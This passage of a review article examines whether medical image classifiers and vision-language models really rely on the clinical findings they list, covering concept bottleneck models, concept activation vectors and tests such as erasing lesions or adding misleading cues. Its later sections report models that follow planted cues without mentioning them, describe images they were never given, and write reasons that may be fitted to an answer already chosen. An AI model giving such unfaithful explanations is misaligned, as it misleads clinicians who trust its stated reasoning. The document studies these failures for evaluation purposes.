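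Colour was also the one feature that the researchers could easily change by itself. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. As expected from the edited pairs, pinker images made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to output "benign" and one of the apps, Scanoma, more likely to output "malignant". The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that colour balance was a decision feature. The evidence for the other features is less direct, because no available method could reliably add a feature such as an atypical pigment network without altering anything else.

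The counts also don't rank the features by importance. A feature may appear often because it is relevant to many images, easy for the generator to change, or easy for dermatologists to notice. A faint change with a large effect on the diagnosis could have a low count.

If these five classifiers had output the seven-point checklist, it would have left out some of what they used, because it has no item for hair, skin grooves or a pink tint. A dermatologist's agreement with a classifier would not reveal this omission either. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

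*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method at Google, in which experts from several disciplines interpret the edited images. The generator can alter any part of the picture, so this method can reveal features that nobody suspected. Masking is poorly suited to finding a pink tint, because there is no single region to cover.

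### Adding a suspected shortcut

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can add it to the image without changing the lesion. In an invented example, a model classifies a photograph of a mole that has no irregular streaks. It gives a melanoma probability of 0.30 and a streaks score of 0.20, where anything above 0.50 counts as present. The researcher then photographs the mole again with a ruler beside it. There are four possible outcomes.

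| Melanoma probability with ruler | Streaks score with ruler | What changes on the screen | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.21 | Nothing | No sign that the ruler matters for this mole |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | The diagnosis becomes "melanoma" | The ruler is a decision feature, and the list omits it |
| 0.31 | 0.80 | "Irregular streaks" appears in the list | The item responds to the ruler, but the diagnosis hardly depends on the item |
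| 0.70 | 0.80 | Both change | The ruler affects both, perhaps by separate routes |

Any of these can happen in a multi-task model. In a bottleneck model, if the diagnosis changes but the list doesn't, a score may have changed without crossing 0.50, for example from 0.20 to 0.45. The researcher should therefore record the exact scores. If none of them changed, the model has a side channel.

When both outputs change in a bottleneck model, she can set the streaks score back to 0.20 and leave the ruler in the picture. If the melanoma probability returns to 0.30, the ruler had raised it through that score. If it stays at 0.70, the ruler had raised it through other items or a side channel.

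If nothing changes, the test shows only that this ruler doesn't affect the model's output for this mole. A probability that is already 0.99 can hardly rise, so the test needs many lesions, including borderline ones. It also needs a control, such as a plain strip of the same size, because the ruler covers some skin and may change the camera's colour balance. Photographing the mole with and without the ruler, as researchers did with surgical ink, avoids the unnatural edges of a pasted ruler but may introduce small differences in lighting or angle.

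Results for one artefact may not carry over to another. Mollapour and colleagues added a date or a hospital logo to their retinal photographs and measured how much the explanations before and after overlapped, where 1 is complete overlap. Adding a date changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc little, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.98. With the logo, the overlap stayed above 0.90 in three datasets but fell to 0.45 in the fourth.

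*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies models that discover their own items, some of which may be shortcuts, such as the background of a bird photograph. An expert can delete such an item, but the remaining items may still carry part of the same information. In dermatology, deleting a "ruler" item would not stop the "irregular streaks" item from responding to rulers.

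Their method therefore retrains the model after the deletion. It uses the deleted item's scores to find training images that break the usual pattern, such as a water bird photographed on land, and gives them more weight. It also adds altered copies of images that follow the pattern. On datasets with known shortcuts, this raised accuracy on the group of images the model handled worst by up to 26% over the original model. The method only works if the shortcut has an item that an expert can recognise and mark. For example, if the ruler only affects the streaks score, there is no ruler item to delete.

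### Models that tie each item to a region

Some newer models build the location of the evidence into the item itself. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) is an early example, which aims to derive each item from the most relevant part of the image. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, divide the image into a grid of 256 positions. Each position receives a value e for the item, and the item's score is their average:

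score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₅₆) / 256

The grid therefore shows exactly how much each position contributed to the score. During training, the model learns from people's outlines of the relevant parts to put high values inside the outline and low values outside it. Removing all the training on regions hardly changed the accuracy of the items or the final answers, but the share of items whose strongest evidence lay in or near the right region fell by 35.1 to 80.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. With outlines for only 5% of the training images, the model beat every competing method on this measure. This would matter in medicine, where outlines are expensive.

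A high value in the right place does not prove that the model used that part of the image, because the network mixes information from across the image before it calculates the grid. A value at a bird's beak may partly depend on its tail. Yan and colleagues therefore also train the model on altered images, so that an item's score falls more when its own region is obscured than when another region is.

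In a separate test, obscuring the correct region lowered the score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations on average, depending on the dataset. Without this part of the training, the score fell by 0.10 to 0.84. Obscuring a control region lowered it by at most 0.21, with or without that training. The training made the scores depend more on the correct regions, though obscuring them still had little effect in at least one dataset. None of the datasets was medical.

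Saralajew and colleagues prevented the mixing by using a network in which each value can depend only on a small patch of the image. The accuracy of predicting a bird's species from the item scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the earlier accuracy had come from outside those patches. But this restriction did not guarantee that the network used the right patch. When they trained it with the same labels for every bird of a species, it still used the head to predict items about the wings and tail.

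Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the items on the internal numbers of an image generator. To locate an item, they strengthen or weaken it by several amounts, generate the resulting pictures and mark the pixels that consistently change. They tested the method on chest X-rays and on 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma-related items. The model averaged 63% across the seven items on a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms, the same as the best competing method.

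A user who strengthened "irregular streaks" and saw a ruler change would have found a shortcut. But Fang and colleagues support their claim of better localisation only with example pictures, in which the marked areas look precise. They could have measured how often the marked areas were correct, because the skin dataset includes experts' annotations of where the findings are.

A model that always used the right region could still use the wrong property of it. A score for irregular streaks might respond to dark pigment at the edge of the mole, where streaks also appear. A pink tint covers both the lesion and the surrounding skin, so it could change the item and the diagnosis while every map highlighted the lesion. Detecting such errors would require changing the colour without changing the shape of the streaks.

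## Lists fitted to a classifier after it has been trained

A hospital that already uses a diagnostic network may want to know whether the network relies on the findings that doctors look for. Multi-task and bottleneck models can't answer that, because they require training a new network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that leaves the network unchanged and looks for named findings in the numbers the network computes.

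### Finding a direction for an item

The method starts with two sets of images, for example moles with irregular streaks and moles without. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each image. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of points. The arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the moles with streaks, is the concept activation vector for streaks.

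The position of a new mole along this arrow indicates whether it has streaks. A second calculation estimates whether streaks matter to the diagnosis. It moves the activations a tiny distance ε in the direction of the arrow and measures how fast the melanoma score changes:

S = limit, as ε → 0, of [score(a + εv) − score(a)] / ε = ∇score(a) · v

Here a is the row of activations, v is the arrow scaled to length 1, and ∇score(a) lists how steeply the score rises with each activation. If S is positive, more of the item would raise the melanoma score for that image. Kim and colleagues summarise a diagnosis by the share of its images for which S is positive.

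Any two sets of images produce an arrow, even sets chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images as the negative examples. They keep an item only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) reports a smaller version of this check, with 20 negative sets per item.

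### Present in the network but not used

The tiny network described earlier had two shared numbers, h₁ for ink and h₂ for irregular streaks, and its melanoma score was 6h₁ − 3. Suppose a researcher collects example moles in which ink and streaks vary independently. The arrow for streaks then points along h₂ alone, so v = (0, 1) and S = 6 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The researcher can read streaks from this network perfectly, but needs the second calculation to see that they have no effect on the diagnosis.

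The calculation also fails if every example with streaks has ink and no other example does. The best boundary then runs diagonally, the arrow becomes (0.71, 0.71), and S is 6 × 0.71, or about 4.3. The summary score for streaks would be 100%, although all of the arrow's influence comes from ink. Repeating the test with random images wouldn't expose the error, because the arrow does affect the diagnosis and only its name is wrong.

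An example from Kim and colleagues shows such mixing. They made an arrow from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that an arrow can be entangled with other items in this way, be inconsistent between layers, or depend on where the item appears in the image.

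Some findings may also be hard to read from a trained network, as Koh and colleagues found when they tried to recover the items on their list from standard networks.

### Which findings a skin classifier seemed to use

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), Lucieri, Malik and colleagues applied the method to a network that another laboratory had trained on 9,640 images. The network distinguished naevi, melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless waxy growths). For examples of each finding, they used 823 images from Derm7pt and 200 from PH², a smaller collection. They made each arrow 20 times from different samples and compared the results with 50 arrows made from images with random labels.

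With the Derm7pt examples, every finding was easier to read from the network than random labels were. With PH², many findings did little better than random labels, probably because there were too few positive examples. The influence scores mostly matched the textbooks. Typical pigment networks, regular streaks and regular dots or globules counted towards "naevus", while atypical networks, irregular streaks, regression structures and blue-white veils counted towards "melanoma". Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related findings much as dermatologists do.

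The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Irregular findings are more common in melanomas, so the positive examples for "irregular streaks" probably included many more melanomas than the negative ones. An arrow from one set to the other would then point partly towards whatever the network uses to recognise melanoma, which could be ink. The random labels were unrelated to the diagnosis, so they did not control for this. A better test would compare melanomas with and without streaks.

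The results for seborrhoeic keratosis fit this suspicion. Apart from pigment networks, the findings influenced this diagnosis and that of melanoma in much the same way. One would expect this if the arrows mainly separated naevi from everything else. Lucieri and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures do occur in these growths.

### Turning directions into a written list

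*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that turns such arrows into sentences for a dermatologist, to explain a network that distinguishes melanomas from naevi. Each sentence lists the findings the system detected and grades the evidence for each as moderate or strong. If S is negative for the chosen diagnosis, the finding appears after the word "despite".

In one case the network wrongly labelled a lesion a naevus, and the text listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-white veil as evidence against that label. This could prompt a doctor to re-examine the lesion.

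The text uses only the sign of S, because the researchers had no meaningful scale for its size. A finding that barely affects the melanoma score therefore looks the same as one that dominates it. "Strong evidence" refers to whether the finding is present, but a reader could easily think it means the finding mattered a lot.

The items were also unreliable on unfamiliar images. The detectors were graded by F1 score, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms. On test images from the same collections as the examples, scores ranged from 59% for regression structures to 79% for pigment networks. On a separate collection from 2017, they were 52% for streaks and 50% for pigment networks. Lucieri and colleagues describe this result as a failure and blame differences in how experts label findings, as well as hairs and other artefacts in the images.

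### Replacing the last step of the network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model goes further and gives the network a new final step. It keeps the finished layers, which produce the activations a, and calculates one score for each item from that item's arrow:

cₖ = vₖ · a

A simple classifier then learns to predict the diagnosis from the scores c₁ to c_K alone. Because its diagnosis depends on these scores, the list is not a post-hoc explanation of the new model, despite the name. But the list describes a substitute for the original classifier, and the two may reach the same answers in different ways.

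The developer still needs examples of each item on the list. These can come from another collection that experts have already labelled, or a vision-language model can label the hospital's own images. Both options save a lot of work. Developers often judge the result by whether the substitute diagnoses as accurately as the original classifier.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested that standard by giving the model random arrows that had no meaning. They kept the arrows fixed and trained only the final classifier. On photographs of birds, two collections of everyday objects and artificial shapes, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more random arrows. Models with named items were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random arrows.

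The tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose its two item scores are arbitrary mixtures of ink and streaks:

c₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

c₂ = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

A developer could label c₁ and c₂ "blue-white veil" and "regression structures". The final step can then learn the formula 3.6c₁ + 4.8c₂ − 3, which simplifies to 6h₁ − 3. The substitute gives exactly the same diagnoses as the original and still bases them entirely on ink, but its list contains two clinical findings.

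Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, then m random arrows are almost certain to preserve all the information in them, and a final step can reproduce the original output exactly. The proof assumes that these directions form a flat space and that the original classifier's last step is linear. Real activations only approximate a flat space, but they seem to vary in far fewer directions than the number of values they contain, which helps explain why a modest list of meaningless items can be enough.

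### Wrong examples and wrong labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues call item scores "faithful" when they match the true items, which is called accuracy here. They measured it on artificial images of single objects, because they needed pictures in which every item was known. Each object had a shape, a colour and a texture, and the model had to name the combination out of 36 possible ones.

They evaluated each set of arrows twice, first with a final step that learned from the item scores as usual, and then with a fixed rule that gives the right answer when the items are right, such as "red, striped and square means red striped square". The fixed rule can't compensate for bad item scores the way a learned final step can.

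| Source of the examples or labels | Items correct | Accuracy with a learned final step | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of picture, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the item | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the item | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of picture, a quarter of the labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
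| Same kind of picture, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind of picture, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

CLIP measures how well a text matches an image, and Grounding DINO finds objects from a written description. Accuracy with a learned final step was almost perfect in every row, so it did not show that some of the items were badly wrong. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed rule did little better than guessing. The 85% accuracy for its items overstates how well it detects them, because most items are absent from any one picture and a model that seldom detects anything will usually be right.

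The fourth row shows what can happen when the examples look different from the images the model will diagnose. A developer might take examples of a blue-white veil from a dermatology teaching atlas and apply the resulting arrow to pictures from another hospital's dermatoscope. The arrow might then no longer point towards veils, even though the definition of a veil is the same.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check for this problem that needs no item labels for the hospital's own images. They train a small classifier to tell the activations of the two collections apart. If it is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the distance between the collections is approximately

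d = 2(1 − 2ε)

This distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. The items lost more accuracy on the new images when the distance was larger, with a correlation above 0.9 for the artificial shapes and above 0.85 for birds. A hospital could use this measure to reject an unsuitable set of examples before anyone sees a list.

Wrong labels do less damage if the errors are random. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the items were still 98% correct, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They don't cancel if the labelling model makes the same mistake on the same kind of image, for example by reporting streaks whenever a lesion is dark. Formally, the arrow stays correct if the following average is zero for every activation aⱼ:

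average of (machine label − true label) × aⱼ = 0

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with the activations. This requires true labels for at least a sample of images. The correlation alone can also mislead. It was lowest for Grounding DINO's labels (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP's), yet the fixed rule almost always failed with them.

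Even when the items are accurate, the substitute may not use them as named. Every item in the first row of the table was correct, but a separate test showed that the learned final step still used leaked information. None of these experiments used medical images, so it isn't known how severe the problems are in dermatology or radiology.

### Keeping the original classifier and naming its features

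*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original classifier's last step instead of using a substitute. In its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, a language model first proposes 25 short visual descriptions for each diagnosis. Another model, which matches images with text, then scores each description at every position in a grid, with a small red circle drawn on the image to mark the position.

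These scores form a table S, with a row for each position and a column for each description. The activations of the original network form a second table, A. The computer finds the directions W that come closest to satisfying

A ≈ S Wᵀ

so that each description has its own direction in the network's activations. For a new image, the method works out how much of each direction is needed to rebuild the activations. It can then remove the most important items, pass what is left to the original last step and record how much the prediction deteriorates. This tests dependence more directly than the accuracy of a substitute does.

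On photographs of the retina, the method had a deletion score of 0.954, where a higher score means that removing the items does more damage. The best of three competing methods, which find directions but don't name them, scored 0.863. On 10,015 dermoscopic images of skin, the method scored only 0.418, and the best competitor scored 0.366.

Heat maps suggested that removing the named items for skin lesions changed the prediction little because the evidence inside the lesion was still there. Most of these items lay on the lesion's border or the skin around it. For a naevus, "skin irregularity" and "irregular shape" formed a ring around the edge, and the pigmented centre was inactive. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the margin and nearby skin. Akash and colleagues conclude that the items often tracked the lesion's shape and context instead of the internal structures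 that dermatologists weigh most.

The retinal result is much better, but a high deletion score shows only that the classifier depends on a direction, not that the direction is named correctly. The image-text model helps to fit the directions but isn't used to explain a new image, so a direction called "drusen-like structures" might respond to something that accompanies those yellow deposits. The language model also proposes its descriptions for a named disease, so the list may simply restate the diagnosis, as Explicd's can. Checking the names would require experts' outlines of each finding, but the paper supports them with example pictures instead.

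The method may not suit newer networks. On a vision transformer, the heat maps for everyday photographs spread across the background, and the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. The deletion score was 0.02, but Akash and colleagues warn that it isn't comparable with the other scores, because that network's last step uses a summary that their deletion leaves intact.

### A good copy also copies the shortcut

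Another approach is to find and select features before naming them, so that only the selected ones need names. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large pool of features, only a few of which are active at once. The system compares a small model with the original classifier, finds the images on which they disagree most, and looks for regions that matter to the original but not to the small model. It adds the feature that best explains the disagreement and repeats the process.

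Stammer and colleagues warn that this procedure selects features because they reduce disagreement with the original classifier, whether or not they are medically sound. If the original relies on a shortcut, the copy will reproduce it. This helps someone auditing the original, provided that the feature is named accurately. If the presence of a ruler raises the melanoma score, an auditor could spot the problem from an item named "ruler" but would miss it if the same item were named "irregular border".

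The researchers argue that people can check a few dozen names more easily than thousands. This argument is stronger for everyday photographs than for skin lesions. On three collections of everyday objects and animals, the small model needed 27 features or fewer to reach 90% of its full accuracy. On skin lesions it needed 135, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The final step trains the copy on the correct diagnoses instead of the original classifier's answers, so the two can differ. On one collection of flowers, the copy was more accurate than the original.

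### Examining a model already in use

Despite these weaknesses, a hospital can use the basic method without retraining the network. It needs access to the network's activations, but a few examples of each item can be enough. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures of each item were enough to find that a network associated dumbbells with arms. The hospital can also choose items that the developer never considered, including suspected shortcuts such as rulers.

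Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks whose behaviour they could establish independently. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different levels of caption reliability. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see which had depended on the captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the influence scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

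The same researchers examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the influential findings were those that doctors use. For grade 1, the scores were also high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. The network often graded these cases as 2, so the high scores suggested a possible cause of a known error. The doctor who reviewed the result wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. To confirm the cause, the researchers would have had to change the aneurysms in the images, as in a masking test, and see whether the grade changed.

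## Lists written by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary sentences, such as "The lesion has an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks, which suggests melanoma." It needs no separate output for each finding, and a doctor can ask it about findings that its developers never listed. But nothing in the design ensures that the diagnosis depends on the findings the model states. Researchers therefore test the stated reasons by changing the image, the question or the reasons and recording how the answer changes.

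### Reasons after the answer and reasons before it

These models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token from the image, the question and the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The order of the answer a and the reasons r therefore matters. If the answer comes first, the probability of the whole response to an image x and a question q is

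P(a, r | x, q) = P(a | x, q) × P(r | a, x, q)

The first factor does not contain r. The model has already fixed its answer when it starts writing its reasons, so the reasons cannot have caused the answer. They may still be faithful if the same features of the image led to both the answer and the reasons. But a model that answered "melanoma" because of a dot of ink could write equally fluent sentences about streaks.

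With the reasons first, the formula becomes

P(r, a | x, q) = P(r | x, q) × P(a | r, x, q)

The answer can now depend on the reasons. But the second factor still includes the image and the question, so the model can also take its answer directly from them rather than from the reasons. The image is a side channel, as in Knee-xRAI.

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models: MedGemma-4B, Lingshu-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each model first chose a category for a mammogram, then gave a confidence score for every option, and finally explained its choice in one sentence. The answer and the explanation usually matched. For every model and task, fewer than 5% of cases had a wrong answer with an explanation that pointed to the right category.

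This agreement did not make the explanations reliable. When the models assigned BI-RADS categories in one of the two collections, the answer and the explanation were both wrong in 56% of cases for MedGemma and 92% for Qwen2-VL. Grading only the answer can also miss an explanation that contradicts it. In one case InternVL3 gave the correct category, 0, which means that the patient needs further imaging, but then described the breast as normal, which corresponds to category 1.

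Asking a model to describe an image before diagnosing it can change its answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model gave one in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. When told to describe the lesion first, it gave one in 28%. The description probably influenced the answer, although the different instructions may also have had an effect.

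### What the training rewards

Vision-language models learn from text that accompanies medical images, as did the earlier system that was trained on chest X-ray reports to justify its diagnoses. Developers increasingly add step-by-step rationales to the training data, many of them written by other models. *OpenMedReason* (2026) gave a model the image, the question and the correct answer, and asked it to explain why the answer is correct. A second model then tidied the draft.

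*Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the models that write the rationales receive an expert's box around the target in the image. One medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the rationales for plausibility, consistency and agreement with the target, and found minor to moderate reasoning errors in 35.

These rationales may come before the answer in the training examples, but whoever wrote them already knew the answer. A model that imitates them learns what reasons for a correct answer look like. It can imitate them well even if it settles on its answer first and then writes reasons to fit.

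Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) describe the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward can strengthen the link between the findings and the answer if writing down the findings helps the model answer correctly, but a correct answer earns the same reward even if the findings had no effect on it.

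### Taking the image away

Vision-language models can describe visual details without receiving an image, so the findings they list may not come from the photograph. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. They tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from images that were not attached, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or declined. Melanoma was among its most common diagnoses.

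The same researchers gave models the questions from standard tests without the images. On a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 was right 65.5% of the time with the images and 43.9% without them. Some of the correct answers without images are legitimate, because a written case history can be enough to identify the disease. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) reports similar correct guesses from six leading models of that year, which also gave convincing but flawed reasoning.

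Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A reader therefore cannot tell from a good explanation whether the model used the X-ray, or was even given one.

Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models ignore the images they are given. To find out how much an image contributes, a researcher has to ask the same questions with and without it. Zafar and colleagues did this with 400 questions from four medical collections, using the real image, a blank grey image, the real image cut into small squares and shuffled, and no image.

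| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

The original model lost 22 percentage points without the image, while the version trained on image questions lost 4. Rewarding correct answers seems to have made the trained version better at answering without the image. The result also depends on how the researcher removes the image, since the trained version did worse with a blank picture than with none.

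### Erasing only the lesion

Removing the whole image changes everything at once, and a model may respond to the obvious absence of a picture. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, removed only the lesion. They took 219 images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and used software to fill the lesion area with plausible surroundings. They then asked a yes/no question, such as whether the image showed a polyp. As a control, they filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their score is

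evidence sensitivity gap = (share of erased images answered "absent") − (share of control images answered "absent")

where a request to refer the case also counts as "absent". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing.

The study covered nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it applies to recent systems. The models answered correctly for 82.9% to 88.8% of the original lesion images. With the lesion removed, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of images, and their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. None of them reported a finding on a blank image, so a blank-image test alone would have missed the problem.

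Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures in one sample, and on those 20 the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on average. The models gave no reasons in this test, but if a model answers "polyp" with or without the polyp, a sentence about the polyp's shape is at best part of the explanation of its answer.

### Adding a misleading cue

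A cue test adds something to the input that should not affect the answer, such as a note suggesting the wrong diagnosis. If the model changes its answer to match the note but does not mention the note in its reasons, the reasons are missing a decision feature.

Moll and colleagues (2025) used this test on questions about chest X-rays. According to the summary in Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), *Position, Not Provenance*, they added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, and checked whether the model mentioned this cue in its reasoning. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its explanations.

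Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, ran more detailed cue tests on non-medical images. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers took 50 scenes that it had answered correctly and added marks to the image suggesting that a wrong option was correct. The model then chose that option in 44 scenes, and in 40 of them its reasons did not mention the marks. In one example, it had correctly called a polygon purple but described it as red when the marks were present. A dermatologist who read a similar description of a mole would think the model was reporting what it had seen.

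A model can mention a cue in its reasons and still be misled by it. When the researchers added a misleading text hint to the marks, the model chose the wrong option in 49 of the 50 scenes, but it mentioned at least one cue in all but 6. Most explanations for these errors mentioned the text but not the marks. In a related test on 40 scenes, the researchers asked the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues first. The number of errors with no mention of a cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong option 39 times.

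Small tests of newer models gave very different results. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions comparing images and never mentioned them, but it followed them in none of 48 questions about recoloured photographs. On polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 scenes and mentioned them every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 15 of 36 scenes and twice failed to mention them. The results vary too much between tasks to predict how the same models would handle ink or a referring doctor's note in dermatology.

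### Changing a stated finding

The most direct way to test the reasons a model writes before its answer is to change them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues on multiple-choice medical questions. They removed one reasoning step at a time and counted a step as causal only if removing it changed the prediction.

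Bhowal and Mahanta applied a similar idea to images. They tested two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 radiology questions each and drew their main results from the roughly 500 that had a fixed set of answers. Suppose a model is asked whether the heart is enlarged, writes that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" and answers yes. Another language model changes one detail, for instance from "enlarged" to "normal in size", so that the text now implies the answer no. The researchers then return the edited text with the same image and record the new answer. The score is

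faithfulness score = (answers that match the edited text) / (cases where the edit implies a different answer)

They gave the text back to the model in two ways. In the first, they quoted it in a new prompt as "evidence" and told the model to rely only on that evidence. A model might follow such text just because the user told it to. In the second, they inserted the text where the model's own reasoning would go, and the model continued from it.

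| Edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Inserted, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content. The low figures for left and right matter because mixing up the two can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

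To measure deference, the researchers removed the instruction to rely only on the evidence. MedGemma then changed its answer in 46.9% of cases, down from 55.9%, so part of its apparent faithfulness had come from following that instruction. LLaVA-Med showed no clear change, but it responded strongly to how the prompt labeled the text. It adopted the edited answer in 73.5% of cases when the text stood in place of its own reasoning, but in only 16.0% when the prompt called the text "your own earlier finding". MedGemma followed a note slightly more often when the label attributed it to a senior radiologist than to a medical student.

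This is good evidence that text placed before the answer affects these two models, but weaker evidence that their original reasons produced their original answers. LLaVA-Med's reasons averaged fewer than 11 words, and a sentence such as the one about the heart practically states the answer, so changing it amounts to suggesting a different one. LLaVA-Med also wrote ordinary prose instead of the requested reasoning format, so the researchers may have placed its reasons somewhere other than where the model wrote them.

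In an experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, a suggested answer helped a model more than the reasons that had accompanied it. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, along with text to continue from. The model was right 30 times when the text was the reasons it had written without the cues, including the answer. It was right 38 times when given only that answer, and once when given the reasons with the answer removed. The shortened reasons were mostly generic, so more specific observations might have helped more.

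Researchers can insert text as a model's own reasoning only if the model is open. With most commercial systems, they can only supply the text in a message, which is the weaker of the two tests. The high scores for LLaVA-Med and MedGemma therefore may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Heatmaps as a check on the text

A doctor who doubts a written reason might ask for a heatmap of the regions that the model attended to. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether such maps are reliable on chest X-rays. They examined three versions of MedGemma-4B, as well as LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent. They compared the heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings, and then with more exact outlines. They also hid small patches of the X-ray one at a time and recorded how much hiding each one changed the model's preference for its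 answer.

Every model whose heatmaps were tested failed at least one check. The original MedGemma's heatmaps covered the correct boxes less than they covered boxes placed at random. No vision-language model had more than 22% of its heatmap inside the radiologists' outlines. For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the highlighted patches tended to matter less to the answer, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but the model hardly used the image and gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time.

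CheXagent does not provide such heatmaps, so the researchers hid the area the radiologists had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random area. Hiding the boxed area had a clearly larger effect in one collection of X-rays but not in another. The model can therefore use the right region in some images.

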